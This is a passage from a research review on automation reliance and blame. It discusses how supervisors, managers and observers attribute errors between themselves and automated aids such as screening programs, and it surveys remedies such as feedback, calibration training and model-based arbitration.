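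A sense of duty can also make people rely more on a program. In van Maanen's experiment, students who felt more responsible for the result followed the program's conflicting advice more often. An officer might feel obliged to use her own judgement, or to get the answer right by whatever means. Dzindolet and colleagues expected high stakes to make people rely on their own efforts, and cited interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. But they also predicted that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in their experiments, so it is unclear from their framework how high stakes affect reliance.

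A third possibility is that people can see only their own reasons. The officer knows that she cleared a bag because the dark shape had the outline of a hairdryer. The program marks the bag as a threat without giving a reason. She may therefore favor her own judgment even if she thinks the program is more reliable overall. Van Maanen's results support this explanation, since relative understanding predicted reliance about as well as relative trust did.

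Some support also comes from real workplaces. Balfe and colleagues watched experienced railway signallers at four British signalling centres for 90 minutes each and compared what they did with their answers to a questionnaire about trust. An automated system set most of the train routes, but it did not show which route it would set next, so signallers had to decide from experience when to step in. Understanding the automation was the strongest aspect of trust in the questionnaire, ahead of the reliability and competence that laboratory studies usually emphasise. Balfe and colleagues suggest this is because safety-critical automation is already very reliable. If every system works nearly all the time, reliability can't explain much of the difference in how people treat them.

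People may also dislike changing an answer they have already given. This would affect a supervisor who answers first, even if she had no opinion about the machine. All of these explanations could be partly right, and most experiments on disuse can't separate them because they record only whether people followed the aid.

### An experiment that would follow the whole chain

To show that explanations affect reliance, researchers would have to vary the explanations while keeping the performance records the same. They could give every officer the same results, with the program right on 75 bags and the officer on 70. They would tell some officers that a technician had traced most of the program's errors to a loose cable and fixed it, and tell others that the program had never learned to recognise certain objects. Separately, they would tell half of each group that most of their own errors had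 been caused by screen glare, which a new screen had removed, and tell the other half that they had not learned to recognise certain objects.

The researchers would then ask officers to predict both scores for the next 100 bags, and record whose answer they followed whenever they disagreed with the program. If explanations affect reliance by changing perceived reliability, the story about the cable should raise the predicted score for the program and lead officers to follow it more. Another group would hear the same stories but also be told both scores in advance, so the stories should not affect whose answer they follow. If officers in that group still followed the program more after hearing about the cable, the story must have affected them in some other way, perhaps by making the program easier to understand.

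A clear result would show only that people respond sensibly to what they hear about causes, not that their own explanations are biased. To show bias, researchers would need a second experiment in which they leave the causes unclear, ask officers to explain both sets of errors, and test whether those explanations predict how much officers rely on the system for later bags, after accounting for relative trust, understanding and responsibility.

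Existing research covers parts of this design. Balfe and colleagues cite studies in which telling operators why automation might err maintained their trust in it and use of it. These studies come closest because they connect the cause of errors to reliance, but explaining why a program fails also makes it easier to understand, which could itself account for the effect. Driggs (2024), in *The role of cues and the moderating impact of causal attributions*, used Weiner's theory to study how trust in automation changes over time. Driggs treats explanations as a *moderator*, which changes the strength of another effect, but the chain needs them to be a *mediator*, a step through which the effect passes. The outcome in that work is also trust, not reliance. No published experiment appears to have varied people's explanations of both their own errors and a machine's, and then traced the effects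 through to reliance.

A rough version of the second experiment may need no new participants. Van Maanen's students rated the causes of errors after the first block, then worked through another 100 trials with the same program. The researchers could check whether students who excused themselves more than they excused the program after the first block also followed it less in the second. With only 40 students, they would have a good chance of detecting the link only if the correlation were about 0.43 or higher.

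## Oversight by managers and outside observers

The supervisor is rarely the only person who judges an automated system. If a knife reaches an aircraft, the officer's manager will want to know whether the officer or the program was at fault, and an investigator who has never worked at the checkpoint may want to know too. Each of them sees different parts of the event and has different interests to protect.

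| Judge | What they see | What they have to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The image, the program's mark and her own doubts at the time | Her pride and her job |
| Manager | Statistics, complaints and the officer's account | The decision to buy the program, and the staffing and rules around it |
| Investigator | Records gathered afterwards, with the outcome already known | Little, unless the investigator's employer approved the system |

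Self-serving bias can lead a manager to blame either the officer or the program, depending on whether the manager supported using the program. A manager who chose it can defend that choice by blaming the officer, while one who opposed it might be glad to blame the program. Outside observers have no such stake, so they are a useful comparison. If they judge the program as harshly as the officer does, we don't need self-serving bias to explain her judgement.

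### Measuring the operator's contribution

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) compared people who used a warning system with people who watched them. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs on a simulated quality-control task. One student, the actor, accepted or rejected each item, while the other sat behind and watched. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items, 40 per cent of the total, tended to be taller, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A small square turned red if the warning system classified the item as defective and green if it did not. Actors gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They saw the result after every trial.

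Each pair completed 100 trials with each of two warning systems. The less accurate system classified 69 per cent of items correctly, about as many as an actor could by making the best use of height alone, and the more accurate one classified 87 per cent.

Douer and Meyer measured the actor's share of responsibility as

responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

where X is the actor's decision, Y is the system's signal, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is how hard the decision is to predict, and H(X | Y) is how hard it remains for someone who knows the signal. The ratio is 0 if the actor always follows the system and 1 if the signal gives no clue to what she will do.

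Suppose the screening program marks half of all bags as threats, and the officer agrees with it 90 per cent of the time whichever mark it gives. To an observer who doesn't know the mark, her answer is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Knowing the mark reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits. Her responsibility is the share that remains, 47 per cent, even though she disagrees with the program on only one bag in ten.

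The measure doesn't show whether those departures help. An officer who ignored the program and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, while one who could find every knife unaided would score zero if the program also found them all, because her answers would always match its marks.

### Interfering with a better system

An actor who made the best use of both sources would have had 69 per cent of the responsibility with the less accurate system and 12 per cent with the more accurate one. The real actors had 81 and 49 per cent, so they deferred more to the more accurate system, but still far less than they should have.

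We can estimate how this affected accuracy from the average response rates. Actors overruled the accurate system on about 15 items in 100, and were right on about 5 of them and wrong on about 10. They got roughly 81 per cent of items correct, when they could have got 87 per cent by always following the square. They overruled the less accurate system on about 29 items in 100 and were right about half the time, so overruling it did not improve their accuracy.

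On a seven-point scale, the actors rated the accurate system's ability to tell items apart at 5.3 or 6.1, depending on which system they had used first, and their own at 3.9, so their interference did not come from thinking they were better than the system. Douer and Meyer suggest that people who feel they contribute little may interfere to stay involved, but they did not ask the actors about this. Two earlier experiments in Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had found the same excess only when people with poor ability used a much better system.

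### What the observers saw differently

After each system, both students rated how much the actor had contributed, with 7 the highest possible rating.

| | Less accurate system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both actors and observers noticed that the actor contributed less with the better system, but observers perceived a smaller drop. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers gave too little weight to how good the system was. They add that a manager, who watches less closely, might be even more biased and might blame a user who had rightly trusted the machine.

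The experiment doesn't establish that last step. The questions were about how far the actor had relied on the system, not about blame, and observers did not rate the actors' contribution higher overall. Actors also did contribute more than they should have with the accurate system. Ratings of 2.5 and 3.1 don't convert to percentages, so we can't tell whether the actors or the observers came closer to the measured 49 per cent.

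The less accurate system provides a better test of self-serving judgement because it was exactly as able as the actor. Actors rated their own ability at 4.3 and the system's at about 3.6. Observers who saw this system first rated it 5.0, slightly above the actor, although that difference could be chance. Self-flattery could explain why the actors differed from these observers, but contrast with a better machine was apparently enough to produce the actors' pattern of ratings. Observers who had already seen the accurate system rated the less accurate one 3.6 and the actor higher, just as the actors did, even though they were not judging their own ability. No one rated the causes of particular errors, so the claim that actors treated the system's errors as more typical than their own is an inference from these ability ratings.

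### Five opinions in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the same measure to an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors on 30 milk tanks report when a tank is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and wrongly reports that a tank is empty. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to look inside costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was correct.

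The factory gets nearly 3,900 correct alerts for every false one. Operators estimate that they correctly remember whether a tank holds milk about nine times in ten, so they would wrongly doubt roughly 390 correct alerts a month. Checking those alerts would cost more than 290,000 shekels and save about 4,500. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which reduces the operator's responsibility to zero.

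The researchers described three incidents to an operator, a shift supervisor, a quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The operator among the five thought this person had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility, while the other four held the person responsible. In another incident, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert was more plausible. The supervisor, quality manager and finance chief judged that operator less harshly, but the production worker did not. In the last incident, an operator doubted a correct alert, went to look, and delayed production. Most of the five approved, although by the cost calculation this was the only operator of the three who had chosen wrongly.

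Their answers suited their positions. The supervisor in the first story had been away from the control room, and production workers have to clean up after such mistakes. But five people are too few to show whether position explains the answers, which Douer and colleagues call anecdotal.

The critics may also have been right about the first incident. The supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a tank lasts about four hours. By the factory's figures, a climb is worthwhile once the evidence is about 580 times more likely with a full tank than with an empty one. An ordinary memory is much weaker evidence than that, but definite knowledge of a recent filling might be strong enough. The supervisor argued that the operator should have called him, and the calculation doesn't include that easier option. Zero responsibility is correct for the average alert but may be wrong for this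 one. Investigators usually have to judge a single event, and Douer and Meyer (2023) have since developed measures for that purpose in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

### Credit and blame from people with no stake

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning device. The device was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the device were on a 200-point scale. When the device was on, they rated it 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. They rated the device about as responsible as the driver for avoiding a crash, but 68 points less responsible for a crash.

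These observers readily credited a machine for success, which fits poorly with the idea that people dismiss its successes as luck. It may also be reasonable that they held it more responsible for good results than for bad ones, since a warning before a near miss probably helped, but a warning before a crash need not have caused it. Longin and colleagues compare the result to an "other-serving bias", in which people judge human advisers the same way.

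In a follow-up with 194 people and a non-AI device, participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was on. But every story ended in a crash, so we don't know whether people would also have praised the non-AI device for preventing one.

Observers' expectations of a machine may affect whom they blame when it fails. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, gave 48 people stories about an analyst who worked with an AI system. Those who believed more strongly in perfect automation blamed the analyst less and the AI more. The cognitive account of self-serving bias predicts the opposite, that they would attribute the failure to something other than the AI. Perhaps they thought the analyst had good reason to trust a nearly perfect system. The sample was small, and the researchers measured these beliefs instead of varying them, so some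 other difference between the participants may explain the result.

*Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) cites a field study in which hospital nurses blamed co-workers for disturbing a delivery robot when it behaved inexplicably. The nurses saw only the robot's odd behavior and had to imagine the cause.

Other comparisons of humans and machines also conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly. Whether a party broke a rule may matter more than whether it was human or machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) report three experiments with 628 people, in which participants blamed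 whichever party had violated a norm, human or machine, and blaming one party reduced the blame for the other. However, both parties in those stories acted independently, while a supervisor usually has a duty to catch the machine's mistakes and can violate an additional norm by missing them.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that institutions can shift blame onto an operator even if nobody is protecting their own pride. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, an operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

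One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish points out that managers had also neglected a recurring filter problem and that valve-testing procedures cut corners to save money.

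Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. American reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the parts. Elish argues that certification contributes to this pattern. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

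Soon after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A federal report later described how the software had misidentified the pedestrian and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking.

Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time they became public, nearly two years after the first. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of being blamed when publicity comes before the investigation.

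These cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often, because Elish chose them to illustrate it. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 also made serious mistakes. A stronger test would compare the early coverage with the final findings for every accident of one kind over several years.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports experiments in which people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid. But observers may have reasons to hold someone responsible who did little to cause an outcome. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* lists the person's authority and duties, whether the consequences were foreseeable, and whether the person had opportunities to prevent the error.

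If Elish is right, the officer and her employer could make opposite mistakes about the same missed knife. The officer might be too quick to blame the program, while her employer might be too quick to blame her.

### Several advisers and a late result

Each of these judgements becomes harder when several systems contribute and the result comes late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players made both choices once a minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. They therefore had to judge as many as 14 choices from a single number. The final screen also displayed every negative score as zero, which hid the difference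 between a narrow defeat and a heavy one.

According to Parakh and Feigh, scores depended mostly on defence, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. Yet after a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and instead launched their attacks later. Parakh and Feigh conclude that these players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

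Parakh and Feigh inferred this from how people played. They also asked players about their trust in each adviser and about its mistakes, but did not analyse the answers. They acknowledge that players who delayed an attack may simply have been keeping aircraft in reserve for defence.

The change may not have been a mistake. Among players who divided their aircraft fairly evenly between attack and defence, early attacks appear to have gone with a bad result at least about two-thirds of the time, and late attacks at most about a quarter of the time. These figures come from converting the study's regression coefficients back into counts. Players who switched to late attacks may have been moving towards what worked, although differences in difficulty between games could also explain the link.

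Results can also be a misleading measure of an adviser's quality. In this design, the easy games had poorly trained advisers and the harder games had fully trained ones. Scores were higher in the easy games, so anyone who judged the advisers by the final score would have preferred the worse ones. A manager who compares a program at a quiet checkpoint with one at a busy checkpoint could make the same error.

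### Overrides, incident reports and autonomy

Douer and Meyer measured the harm from too many overrides in a laboratory, where nobody risked a reprimand. Fear of blame may cause more of them at work. This is still a guess, but the dairy suggests how it could happen. The operator's colleagues judged someone who obeyed a false alert more harshly than someone who checked a correct one. An operator who cared about their opinion would make many of the climbs that the cost calculation rules out.

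Incident reports could strengthen this pressure because they record mainly failures. The dairy writes a report when a tank is ruined, but not for the thousands of alerts that operators rightly obey. A manager who reads only the reports will see about one case a month in which operators trusted the sensor and lost the milk. None of these studies tested whether managers allow for this skew.

Blame may also affect how much autonomy an organisation gives a machine. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They held the other potentially liable parties more responsible when the system was fully autonomous. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by keeping a human supervisor, even one who can't do much. The experiment did not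 test whether companies act on this.

Giving the machine too much credit could have the opposite effect. Suppose again that the program outlines 80 of every 100 knives and the officer finds 12 of the remaining 20. A manager who credits the program with all 92 may let it clear bags alone, and the checkpoint will then miss 20 knives in every 100 instead of 8. Longin's participants gave an AI device generous credit for good outcomes, but they did not have to decide whether it could operate without the driver.

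## Ways to correct the judgement

An employer that suspects its officers misjudge a screening program could show them better records, explain the program's errors, correct their opinion of themselves, or use a computer model to choose between the officer's answer and the program's. Researchers have tried all four, mostly in short experiments. Several of these remedies aim to make people use a good aid more, but they can also make people follow it when it is wrong.

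### Showing people the record

If an officer underrates the program because its misses stick in her memory, seeing its full record should help, as it can with alarms. People who have heard many false alarms tend to ignore real ones, but Dzindolet and colleagues cite research in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this "cry wolf" effect.

Error totals had much less effect in the researchers' own experiments, where most students still chose to be paid for their own answers after learning that the program had made far fewer errors. The students' written reasons help explain this, since in one experiment only 23 per cent gave trusting the program less than themselves as a reason for their choice. A better record might persuade those students, but it gives someone who simply wants to be paid for her own work no new reason to choose the program.

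Announcing a program's accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. When students saw the program's answer first, they relied on it too much more often than too little, whether it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. The students had learned the figure early on, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that feedback after every trial might work better, but left that to future research.

Students in the Dutch number task got feedback after every trial and still underestimated both themselves and the program. Because every student got feedback, the experiment can't show whether their estimates would have been worse without it. Van Maanen recommends that designers give such feedback but correct for the extra weight people give to failures. Designers could do this by showing the program's last 100 results next to each new failure.

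Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007), in *Automation usage decisions*, looked at two errors that training has to control. A person makes an *appraisal error* if she misjudges whether she or the machine will do better. She makes an *intent error* if she knows which is better and uses the other anyway. Feedback on results addresses only the first error, which is a reason to combine it with scenario training, as Beck and colleagues did. An employer who checks only whether workers' estimates of who will do better have improved could think feedback has worked even though their choices haven't changed.

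### Explaining the aid's errors

An officer who knows why the program fails can limit her distrust to the kinds of bags that make it fail. Van Maanen suggests making the sources of error visible, or making operators aware of their own biases in explaining errors, but did not test either idea. In support, van Maanen cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues for the claim that telling people why an aid might be mistaken increases their trust in it.

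More trust in an automated aid is an improvement only where people trusted it too little. Suppose a vendor tells an officer who screens bags that the detection program misses knives behind laptops. She should then trust the program more on bags without laptops and less on bags with them. If the explanation merely reassures her, she may forgive errors that she should expect to happen again. Researchers who measure only her average trust would count both reactions as a success.

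Many AI systems can also explain individual answers. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. About half also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's estimate. The researchers had tampered with some of the input data so that the AI was right about only half the cars.

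On average across the 12 cars, people changed a right answer to a wrong one (a harmful change) about once, and a wrong answer to a right one (a helpful change) 0.6 times. Among people whose other beliefs about the AI were equal, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful changes (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and people with those beliefs made more harmful changes (+0.43 together). Overall, people who found the reasoning clearer made slightly more harmful changes (+0.17) and slightly more helpful ones.

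This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds. The researchers controlled whether people saw explanations, but not how clear people found the AI. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with harmful changes (0.11), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The AI was also right only half the time on questions with two answers, so people had nothing to gain on average by following it. If the AI were more accurate, the same increase in reliance might help.

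In *Knowing About Knowing*, some participants saw the AI's advice with an explanation, which highlighted the five most important phrases in the question. The highlighting had no measurable effect on how well they judged themselves or how they used the advice, perhaps because they still had to work out how the phrases fitted together. Only 28 per cent of them called it helpful or very helpful.

### Correcting people's opinion of themselves

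The same experiment also tested a tutorial that showed people their own mistakes. All 249 participants answered four extra questions between two sets of six logic questions. About half of them then saw the right answer to each extra question and, if they had got it wrong, an explanation of why. The AI gave bad advice on two of the four, so the tutorial also revealed the AI's errors.

Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The share of final answers that were right rose from 46 to 51 per cent among people who had overrated themselves, a difference that could be due to chance, and fell from 73 to 55 per cent among those who had underrated themselves. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group overconfident, or less willing to rely on the AI after seeing its mistakes.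 Overall, people who took the tutorial did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance from those who didn't.

Luck could account for much of the drop, since people who score higher than they expected have often had a lucky round. Chance could also explain some of the improvement in self-assessment. Counting the 37 who judged their first score exactly, the 124 people who took the tutorial misjudged that score by an average of about 1.17 questions. If misjudgement on one set of questions did not predict misjudgement on the next, the other 87 would have averaged about 1.17 on the second set without any tutorial. Some people probably do misjudge themselves consistently, in which case the tutorial caused part of the improvement. Comparing the 87 with similar people who got no feedback would show how much.

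Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence in individual answers instead of their opinion of their total score. They measured the mismatch with the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, we group a person's answers by how confident she was, then take the gap between her average confidence and the share she got right in each group:

error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

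Suppose the officer is 90 per cent sure about each of 50 bags and gets 35 right, and 60 per cent sure about each of another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps between her confidence and her accuracy are 20 points and zero, so her calibration error is the average, 10 points.

Ma and colleagues compared three methods in an experiment with 241 people who predicted strangers' incomes without AI.

| Method | What people did | Calibration compared with no method | Drawback |
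|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Gave reasons why their answer might be wrong | Better | More mental effort |
| Bet | Staked up to 10 coins on their answer | No significant difference | Hard to use where betting is inappropriate |
| Feedback | Made 20 practice predictions and saw how their confidence compared with their results | Better | Extra time, and cases with known answers |

All three groups also made more accurate predictions than the group with no method. People with no method were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than did people who had thought of the opposite or received feedback. Supervisors who most need this sort of training may therefore be unlikely to ask for it.

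In a further experiment with 117 people, Ma and colleagues gave about half of them the feedback before they worked with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time and displayed its confidence. The feedback reduced under-reliance (people rejected correct advice less often) but had no significant effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. When people with feedback disagreed with the AI, they were more inclined to follow the more confident judgement, whether their own or the AI's. This led to fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but more when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

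The feedback may have reduced under-reliance mainly by teaching people the task, rather than by helping them use advice better. The feedback group had extra practice with the correct answers, and even before seeing the AI's advice they were right 78 per cent of the time, more often than the AI. Someone who already has the right answer is unlikely to reject the AI when it gives the same one. When people and the AI initially disagreed, the feedback made no significant difference to accuracy.

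Cau and Spano gave 159 people similar feedback and told them whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Those who then worked without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Accuracy improved only among people who received AI advice, and Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing too much with the AI instead of judging its advice carefully.

The experiment also measured two personality traits. People high in *actively open-minded thinking*, the willingness to weigh evidence against a favoured belief, were more accurate and rejected good advice less often. People high in *need for cognition*, a preference for mentally demanding activities, thought more highly of their own abilities but were no more accurate. Employers who choose supervisors for their love of hard problems may therefore end up with people who overrate themselves. The experiment only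 compared people who already differed in these traits, so it doesn't show whether training can make people more open-minded.

### Letting a model choose

Another approach has a computer model choose whose answer to follow, without trying to change the supervisor's opinions. In *Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment*, van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen (2007) built such a model for the Dutch number task.

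For each agent, the model keeps a count of successes, *r*, and a count of failures, *s*. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible level of reliability is. The average of this distribution is the model's estimate of the agent's reliability:

estimated reliability = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*)

There are three possible answers, so the model starts with *r* = 1 and *s* = 2, which gives the one-in-three reliability of a random guess. After each trial it multiplies both counts by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that old results matter less, and then adds 1 to *r* for a right answer or to *s* for a wrong one. With a discount factor of 0.9, one success raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.51, and a failure on the next trial lowers it to 0.39. When the student and the program disagree, the model uses the answer from the one with the higher estimate.

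This rule counts every error in the same way, whoever made it, which keeps excuses from affecting the judgement but also excludes good explanations. If a technician replaces the loose cable that caused most of the program's errors, the rule will still penalise the program until enough new results come in.

The researchers ran the model on answers that 43 students had already given. The students' final choices were right 66 per cent of the time, and the model's would have been right 70 per cent of the time. However, the program was also right on about 70 per cent of trials, so a student who always followed the program would have done about as well as one who followed the model.

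More detailed figures in van Maanen's thesis support the same conclusion. On 48 per cent of trials, either the student or the program was right but not both. The program was right on 65.8 per cent of these trials, while the students picked the right answer on 58.7 per cent and the model on 66.4 per cent. Nearly all of the model's advantage over the students therefore came from favouring the better agent, and hardly any from recognising when the weaker one was right. The model might be more useful in a workplace where some supervisors are better than the program and others worse.

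A more elaborate version also tracked how well the student and the model each chose whom to rely on, and then decided whose choice to follow. It did no better than the simple version.

Both versions need someone to reveal the correct answer soon after each case. An airport that searches only the bags marked as threats would seldom learn about knives in the bags it cleared. The model would then have almost no record of the most dangerous errors.

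Van Maanen later tested this sort of support on 18 people who classified areas from simulated drone video. They could rely on their own judgement, another person's or a decision aid's. In one condition, arrows showed whether they should rely more or less on each of the three. In another, the system took over the choice when it estimated that their trust was far from what the track record justified. On a scale where 1 is perfect, performance was 0.872 without support, 0.894 with the arrows and 0.870 with the takeover. These differences were not statistically significant. People liked the takeover less than the arrows, with median satisfaction ratings of 2 and 3 out of 5.

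People who did badly without support seemed to gain the most from it. But the analysis used each person's unsupported score as both the measure of their competence and the baseline for their gain, so anyone who had an unlucky round without support would look incompetent and then appear to improve.

### When a remedy for disuse causes misuse

An aid's average accuracy can hide cases in which relying on it more does harm. Suppose that 10 of 100 bags contain ceramic blades, which the program always misses, and that it is right on 81 of the other 90. The officer is right on 70 per cent of both kinds of bag. If she follows the program in half of their disagreements, she will get about 75 bags right and catch three or four of the blades. If training persuades her always to follow it, she will get 81 right but catch none of the blades.

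A manager who looked only at the total would call the training a success. But the officer would do even better if she followed the program on ordinary bags and her own judgement on any bag that might hold a ceramic blade. If she could tell these bags apart perfectly, she would get 88 right. Trials of a remedy should therefore count how often people reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice, as Ma and colleagues did, and should count these separately for each type of case.

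### A procedure for reviewing results

Weiner's expectancy principle also suggests a way for supervisors to test their explanations. An officer who blames an error on a temporary cause is making a prediction, and her employer can check it. A review could work like this:

1. Before the officer sees the program's mark, she records her answer, how sure she is, and anything that might be affecting her, such as glare or tiredness. The program's answer goes into the same log.
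2. Once the results are in, she answers the same questions about a sample of her own successes and errors and the program's. Did the cause lie in the agent or in the bag? Would the same thing happen with a similar bag? How many other bags would it affect?
3. A colleague answers the same questions from the images and notes, without knowing whether the officer or the program produced each result.
4. The officer and the program both judge a new set of similar bags, and the employer compares the results with the predictions.

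Suppose the officer and the program each made 30 errors. She blames most of hers on tiredness and predicts that on 30 similar bags she will miss only 5 and the program will miss 25. On the new bags, she misses 18 and the program misses 22. Chance alone could move either figure by about five, so her prediction for the program was reasonable, but she had blamed tiredness for far too many of her own errors.

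Recording her condition in advance lets her keep a genuine excuse and makes it harder to invent one afterwards. Asking the same questions about herself and the program stops her from looking for temporary causes only for her own errors. The colleague's answers help show whether she judged the results differently because of who produced them. Without the successes, nobody would find out whether she was dismissing the program's correct answers as luck.

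Researchers have tested only some parts of this procedure.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the aid's answer | Van Maanen found that the order made no difference to how often students agreed with the program. Matschak and colleagues recommend it but did not test it. |
| Stating confidence and then getting feedback | Ma and colleagues found better calibration. Cau and Spano found no improvement without AI advice. |
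| Asking the same causal questions about both | Van Maanen used this to measure explanations of errors, not to correct them. |
| Hiding who produced each result | Apparently untested as a remedy for this bias |
| Checking explanations against new cases | Apparently untested as a remedy for this bias |

Hiding the source may be difficult, because people and programs make different kinds of mistakes. A colleague who sees an alarm over an ordinary belt buckle may well suspect that the program raised it. The employer can check for this by asking the colleague to guess whether a person or the program produced each result. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the scoring wasn't really blind.
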